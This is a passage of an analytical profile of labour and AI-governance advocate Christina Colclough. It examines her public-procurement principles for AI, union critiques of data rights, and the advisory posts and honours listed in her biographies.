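Colclough's most recent work is about how public bodies in the EU could use their spending on goods and services to influence technology companies. This spending is about €2 trillion a year, or more than 14 per cent of the EU's GDP. She and Hannah Johnston made the detailed case in a chapter of *Algorithmic rule*, a book on AI and democracy in Sweden and beyond, which the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS) published on 5 November 2025. Her FEPS profile also lists her for a Brussels event on AI and decision-making that day.

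Colclough and Johnston would prefer public services to develop their own software, but they accept that this is difficult after decades of outsourcing. They therefore propose six principles for contracts with outside suppliers:

1. Explain what a system is for, how it works and who is responsible for it.
2. Assess its effects on fundamental rights and the environment, before and during use, and publish the results.
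3. Include representatives of workers and the public in governing it.
4. Give the public service access to the data and programming, with joint control of the data.
5. Ban suppliers from selling the data or reusing them, for example to train their own language models, and keep the data in Europe.
6. Train managers and workers to understand and question the system.

Under the fourth principle, they suggest that unions consider a reverse burden of proof. If workers or members of the public allege that a system harms them, the organisation using it would have to prove that it does not. European discrimination law offers a precedent, as it can shift the burden when only one side knows the facts. This could help workers more than a right of access, because they would no longer have to work out how an algorithm operates before complaining about it.

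Some of the chapter's figures are unreliable. Colclough and Johnston write that EU public procurement has grown by 900 per cent since 2009, which would mean the 2009 total was only about €200 billion. Their footnote for the water use of European data centres cites a mathematics paper on the "momentum ray transform". The six principles do not depend on either figure, but suppliers' lobbyists could use the errors to discredit the chapter.

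On 3 June 2026, Colclough made the political case in a Social Europe article, *Europe’s €2 Trillion Lever* (2026), written with Jan Willem Goudriaan, general secretary of the European Federation of Public Service Unions (EPSU), and Simon Vinge, chief economist of the Swedish union Akademikerförbundet SSR. They argue that procurement helps decide which technologies companies develop and which standards become normal, but that governments treat it as bookkeeping. If every tender required an account of a system's energy and water use, for example, firms would have a reason to build less wasteful systems. EPSU sponsored the article and reissued the FEPS chapter as a policy briefing.

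They repeat most of the six principles and add that suppliers should pay their fair share of tax and that governments should consider owning digital infrastructure. They say existing law already allows public buyers to take the environment and rights into account. Colclough and Johnston had wanted the EU to make such criteria mandatory in its revised procurement directive, because most authorities still choose on price alone. The two positions are compatible, but a mandate is more likely to change what a town with a tight budget buys.

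Public buyers have less power over large technology firms than the €2 trillion figure suggests. It includes everything from roads to school meals, and Goudriaan, Vinge and Colclough assume that a significant part goes on digital systems. Amazon, the example in the FEPS chapter, has won public contracts in Europe worth over €1.3 billion in total, but it could afford to lose them because its annual sales run to hundreds of billions. Public buyers would have more influence over smaller suppliers, and still more if they switched suppliers, as the French government and some German authorities are doing by gradually replacing American software with European alternatives.

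### Do data rights help workers who lack power?

Dencik and colleagues offer the most direct test of Colclough's approach, and they cite her 2020 article on both data rights and co-governance. They read six documents that British unions issued between 2018 and 2021, and interviewed senior representatives of 15 unions in 2021. They concluded that data rights mean little unless workers already have a real say in how their workplace operates. Without that say, such rights may distract unions from building power and even make oppressive technology look legitimate.

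Part of the criticism is that data rights belong to individuals and focus on technology, while the underlying problem is the balance of power at work. Colclough largely answers this, because she wants unions to write the rights into collective agreements and oversee the systems jointly with management. She has herself criticised data protection law for treating people one at a time. The successes the interviewees described are also the kind she recommends. The Communication Workers Union accepted a scanning system at Royal Mail on condition that the company did not link the data to pay, and Unite had won an agreement for specially trained workplace technology representatives.

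But collective agreements need a union strong enough to get them and an employer that keeps them. One official told Dencik and colleagues that British agreements are not legally binding, so a company can drop one that no longer suits it. The transport union TSSA had limited some uses of vehicle trackers and wearable devices, but could not get agreements on some other technologies, such as body-worn cameras. Colclough wants a law making co-governance mandatory, which would help, but unions would first have to persuade a government to pass one. Her procurement proposals would partly solve this problem, since a public buyer could require worker representation from a supplier that would never have agreed to it with a union. They would not help workers in a private warehouse with no public contracts.

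The worry about distraction has some support in Colclough's own research. In her report for the TUC, she calls outside companies' access to sensitive data a major concern but acknowledges that none of her interviewees explicitly mentioned it. They talked about faulty software, staff shortages and stress. But they also complained that nobody had consulted them properly about the new systems, which is the problem co-governance is meant to solve.

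Her answer on legitimacy is weaker. One union official told Dencik and colleagues that by taking part in governance "you are sort of sanctioning its use rather than resisting it", though the same official thought taking part might give unions more control from the start. Colclough's 2020 article includes a right to reject tools, and UNI's 2017 principles had a form of veto. But the 27 questions in the co-governance guide don't include whether management should abandon a system altogether, so a shop steward could work through them all and still end up with a well-documented system that the workers never wanted.

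The interviews took place before PSI launched its hub and issued the 2025 guides, and in a country where the law gives unions little help. Dencik and colleagues point to Germany, where works councils, elected bodies that represent a company's employees, can veto some technology. Colclough developed her ideas about cooperation in similarly favourable conditions in Denmark, where IndCo's workforce was fully unionised.

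## Advisory posts and recognitions

Most of Colclough's advisory posts have been with bodies that governments run or consult, and only governments can make the laws and procurement rules she wants. She appears to hold three posts now, as a director of the Partnership on AI and a member of both UNESCO's Women4EthicalAI platform and the OECD's network of AI experts. Her seats at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) and the Carnegie Council have ended.

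### Intergovernmental bodies

Colclough sat on the steering committee of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which governments founded in 2020 to bring research on AI closer to policy. Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* lists 28 countries and the EU as GPAI members. A council took the major decisions, while the steering committee, made up of five government and six non-government members, drew up work plans.

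This was probably the most influential of her intergovernmental posts. Outsiders had a majority of one on the committee, so a labour specialist who won over the others could have added a study of scheduling software, for example, to the work plan, though she could not have made any government act on it. The committee's role in admitting new members was also only advisory. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) let it discuss applicants and pass its views to the Executive Council.

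GPAI has since merged with the OECD's work on AI, and unions have little formal power in its present structure. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, unions can join discussions as observers at the Plenary, which approves the work programme, but they have no say in decisions. A Steering Group prepares proposals between meetings. Its non-government members come from business, civil society and GPAI's expert centres, and the OECD does not list unions separately.

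Colclough's biographies differ on whether she is still on the steering committee of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The one that SAG-AFTRA published uses the past tense and places her on the committee in 2021. The OECD's *Christina Colclough* uses the present tense, as does the biography from the Platform Cooperativism Consortium, which supports online platforms that workers or users own. FEPS's *Christina Colclough* does not mention GPAI.

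These pages look like successive versions of one text. The first three each include a count of her speeches and training sessions over "the last 3 years", and the posts listed for her change as the count rises.

| Biography | Speeches and training | GPAI committee | UN roadmap | Carnegie advisory board | Royal Society of Arts fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Over 150 | Current | Yes | Current | Not mentioned |
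| Platform Cooperativism Consortium | Over 300 | Current | Not mentioned | Current | Yes |
| SAG-AFTRA | Over 400 | 2021 | Not mentioned | Current | Yes |
| FEPS | No number | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |

If this order is right, the hosts that use the present tense have kept old versions, and 2021 is the best available date for the GPAI seat. She may also have served for part of 2020 or 2022, since no version gives a start or end date. The FEPS profile is probably the newest, because it lists her November 2025 chapter and is the only one of the four to mention the Partnership on AI.

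Her position at the OECD is less formal. The organisation consults a network of outside experts on AI, known as ONE AI, and lists Colclough in its Expert Group on AI Risk & Accountability. It classes her under trade unions, although she is there as founder of The Why Not Lab. The category fits her background and clients, but it does not mean that any union chose her to represent it.

The OECD also labels her a "ONE AI Observer", but her biographies call her a member. An observer normally follows a group's work without a member's full standing. The difference matters little here, because the experts only advise and governments adopt OECD recommendations. The OECD links one recording to her name, an hour-long panel from 6 February 2021 on the ethics of AI in the workplace. Her better-documented contribution came earlier, when she was at UNI and UNI worked on the OECD's 2019 AI principles.

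The United Nations entry is the hardest to interpret. Several biographies, including Education International's *Christina J. Colclough*, call her a member of the "UN's Secretary General Roadmap for Digital Cooperation", but the roadmap is a report that António Guterres published in June 2020, not a body with members. She may have joined one of the related expert discussions, but the biographies do not describe what she did. Later versions omit the claim, so it is safest to treat the role as past participation, with no evidence of a vote or a continuing post.

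UNESCO's Women4EthicalAI is a network of experts who help governments and companies involve women equally in designing and using AI. It started in 2023 and has no planned end, according to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024). Its experts also help apply UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, including the chapter on the economy and labour, where Colclough's knowledge is most clearly relevant.

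Colclough is a member of UNESCO's Women4Ethical AI expert platform, according to her FEPS profile, which gives no joining date. Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson joins UNESCO's Women4Ethical AI expert platform* puts the group's membership at 17. Bryson is one of the researchers whose robotics principles UNI borrowed from in 2017. Platform members have an advisory role, and governments need not follow their advice.

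### The Partnership on AI and Carnegie Council

The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, researchers and civil society groups to develop recommendations on AI. It announced Colclough's appointment to its board of directors together with those of Helen King, vice-president of responsibility at Google DeepMind, and Roslyn Docktor, a vice-president at IBM. Three directors, including founding director Francesca Rossi, were leaving at the same time.

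The date of the appointment is uncertain. The announcement uses the name Google DeepMind, which dates from April 2023, and quotes Jerremy Holland of Apple as chair. Holland was chair until 2026, when Jatin Aythora of the BBC succeeded him, so Colclough joined between April 2023 and 2026. The chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, spoke of new developments in AI agents, which makes 2024 or 2025 most likely.

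Colclough is probably still on Partnership on AI's board. Her FEPS profile lists her as a member, and Partnership on AI did not report that she or any other ordinary director was leaving when it announced its new chair and vice-chairs.

This is the only one of her current posts that is likely to give her a vote. Directors of an American nonprofit normally approve its budget and choose its chief executive, though the partnership describes its board members as "trusted advisors" who give strategic guidance. Either way, the board governs only the partnership, not its member companies. A director can argue for research on how warehouse workers experience monitoring, for instance, but cannot make a member company change how it runs its warehouses.

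In the announcement, Colclough said that employers were introducing AI very quickly, often without protecting workers' rights. She hoped to find ways of governing it "so it benefits both management and workers". This resembles her case for co-governance and what she said about Nordic cooperation in 2013.

The seat is harder to reconcile with her complaint that industry dominates the bodies that write technical standards. She has joined a board with directors from large technology companies while urging European governments to use their spending to restrain such companies. The best reason for joining is that the companies would otherwise discuss AI at work with fewer people who know what it is like to be subject to it. The risk is again that she lends them legitimacy, since a company could cite her presence as evidence that it listens to labour even if it negotiates with no union.

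Carnegie Council, an American nonprofit concerned with ethics in international affairs, ran its Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative from 2019 to 2024. The initiative held events and published articles and podcasts on how AI reduces or worsens inequality. Carnegie Council's page *Christina J. Colclough* lists her as a former member of the initiative's board of advisors. Her biographies for the OECD, SAG-AFTRA and the Platform Cooperativism Consortium still describe her as a current member and the initiative as new.

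The post can't have given her as much influence as its title suggests. Carnegie Council's *Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative* lists 46 former advisers, including a former UN human rights chief and a former prime minister of Burkina Faso. A group that large is useful for contacts and finding speakers, but its members can hardly have directed the work together. The council itself wrote that few of the many AI ethics initiatives had had any real impact on the effects of AI.

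On 13 November 2020, Carnegie Council published a podcast in which Colclough and Wendell Wallach, one of the initiative's leaders, discussed AI as a tool for empowering workers. It followed the initiative's first webinar on AI and the future of work. In the council's *L'IA comme outil d'autonomisation des travailleurs, avec Christina J. Colclough* (2020), Wallach introduces her as the author of the union movement's first principles on "human data rights", but her biographies say "Workers' Data Rights". The error obscures the point of UNI's document, which was specifically about workers.

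### A Hall of Fame and a fellowship

Many of Colclough's biographies say she is in an "all-time Hall of Fame" of the world's most brilliant women working on AI ethics. Women in AI Ethics, a California-based nonprofit project founded by Mia Shah-Dand, describes the Hall of Fame more modestly and keeps it alongside an annual list of 100 women.

Women in AI Ethics' *5 Year Impact Report* (2024) lists Colclough among the 40 people in its Hall of Fame. Others include Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist known for her work on privacy; Joy Buolamwini, who exposed racial and gender bias in facial analysis software; and Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. The project's collective chose all 40 for "exceptional contributions to the space of AI Ethics and diversity". The list is unranked and includes non-binary people as well as women.

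The year Colclough joined the Hall of Fame is unclear. Lighthouse3's *Margot Kaminski* (2020), a page about another member, shows that it existed by 3 December 2020. The OECD biography, which seems to date from around 2021, already mentions that Colclough is a member.

That phrase about exceptional contributions is the only basis the collective states for choosing the 40 people in the Hall of Fame. The annual list has more detailed criteria. According to Women in AI Ethics, candidates must identify as women, work mainly on AI ethics and actively promote both responsible AI and diversity. Priority goes to people from underrepresented groups, such as women over 40 and people from outside the United States. A committee reviews the nominations once a year, and its members cannot be candidates. Women in AI Ethics also encourages people to nominate themselves and tries to find 100 new names each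 year.

Shah-Dand's project warns in its impact report that such lists are open to self-selection bias and "are outdated as soon as they are announced". It started the annual list because conference organisers and recruiters kept claiming that they knew no qualified women, or asked for the same few famous ones. Given that purpose, a listing is a recommendation to anyone who needs a speaker or an expert, which is valuable to Colclough because she gives many talks.

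The Hall of Fame is therefore good evidence that people in AI ethics know and respect her work, but not that her proposals are right or that any employer has adopted them. The people who chose her had some connection to her, since Shah-Dand was also one of Carnegie Council's 46 advisers. Such overlaps are common in a field this small, and nothing suggests that this one influenced the choice.

Her fellowship of the Royal Society of Arts (RSA) is weaker evidence of her standing. The RSA is a British charity that promotes social and practical improvement, separate from the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences. People can apply to join, and its tens of thousands of fellows pay a subscription. Fellowship shows that someone supports the RSA's aims and that it has accepted them, but it is not an academic distinction or a judgement on their research.

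Her RSA fellowship appears in the biographies from FEPS, SAG-AFTRA and the Platform Cooperativism Consortium. The RSA's speaker page, *Christina Colclough*, lists her posts at GPAI, Carnegie Council and the OECD but not the fellowship. The page also includes the UN roadmap, which only the older biographies do, so the RSA probably published the page before she became a fellow and never updated it.
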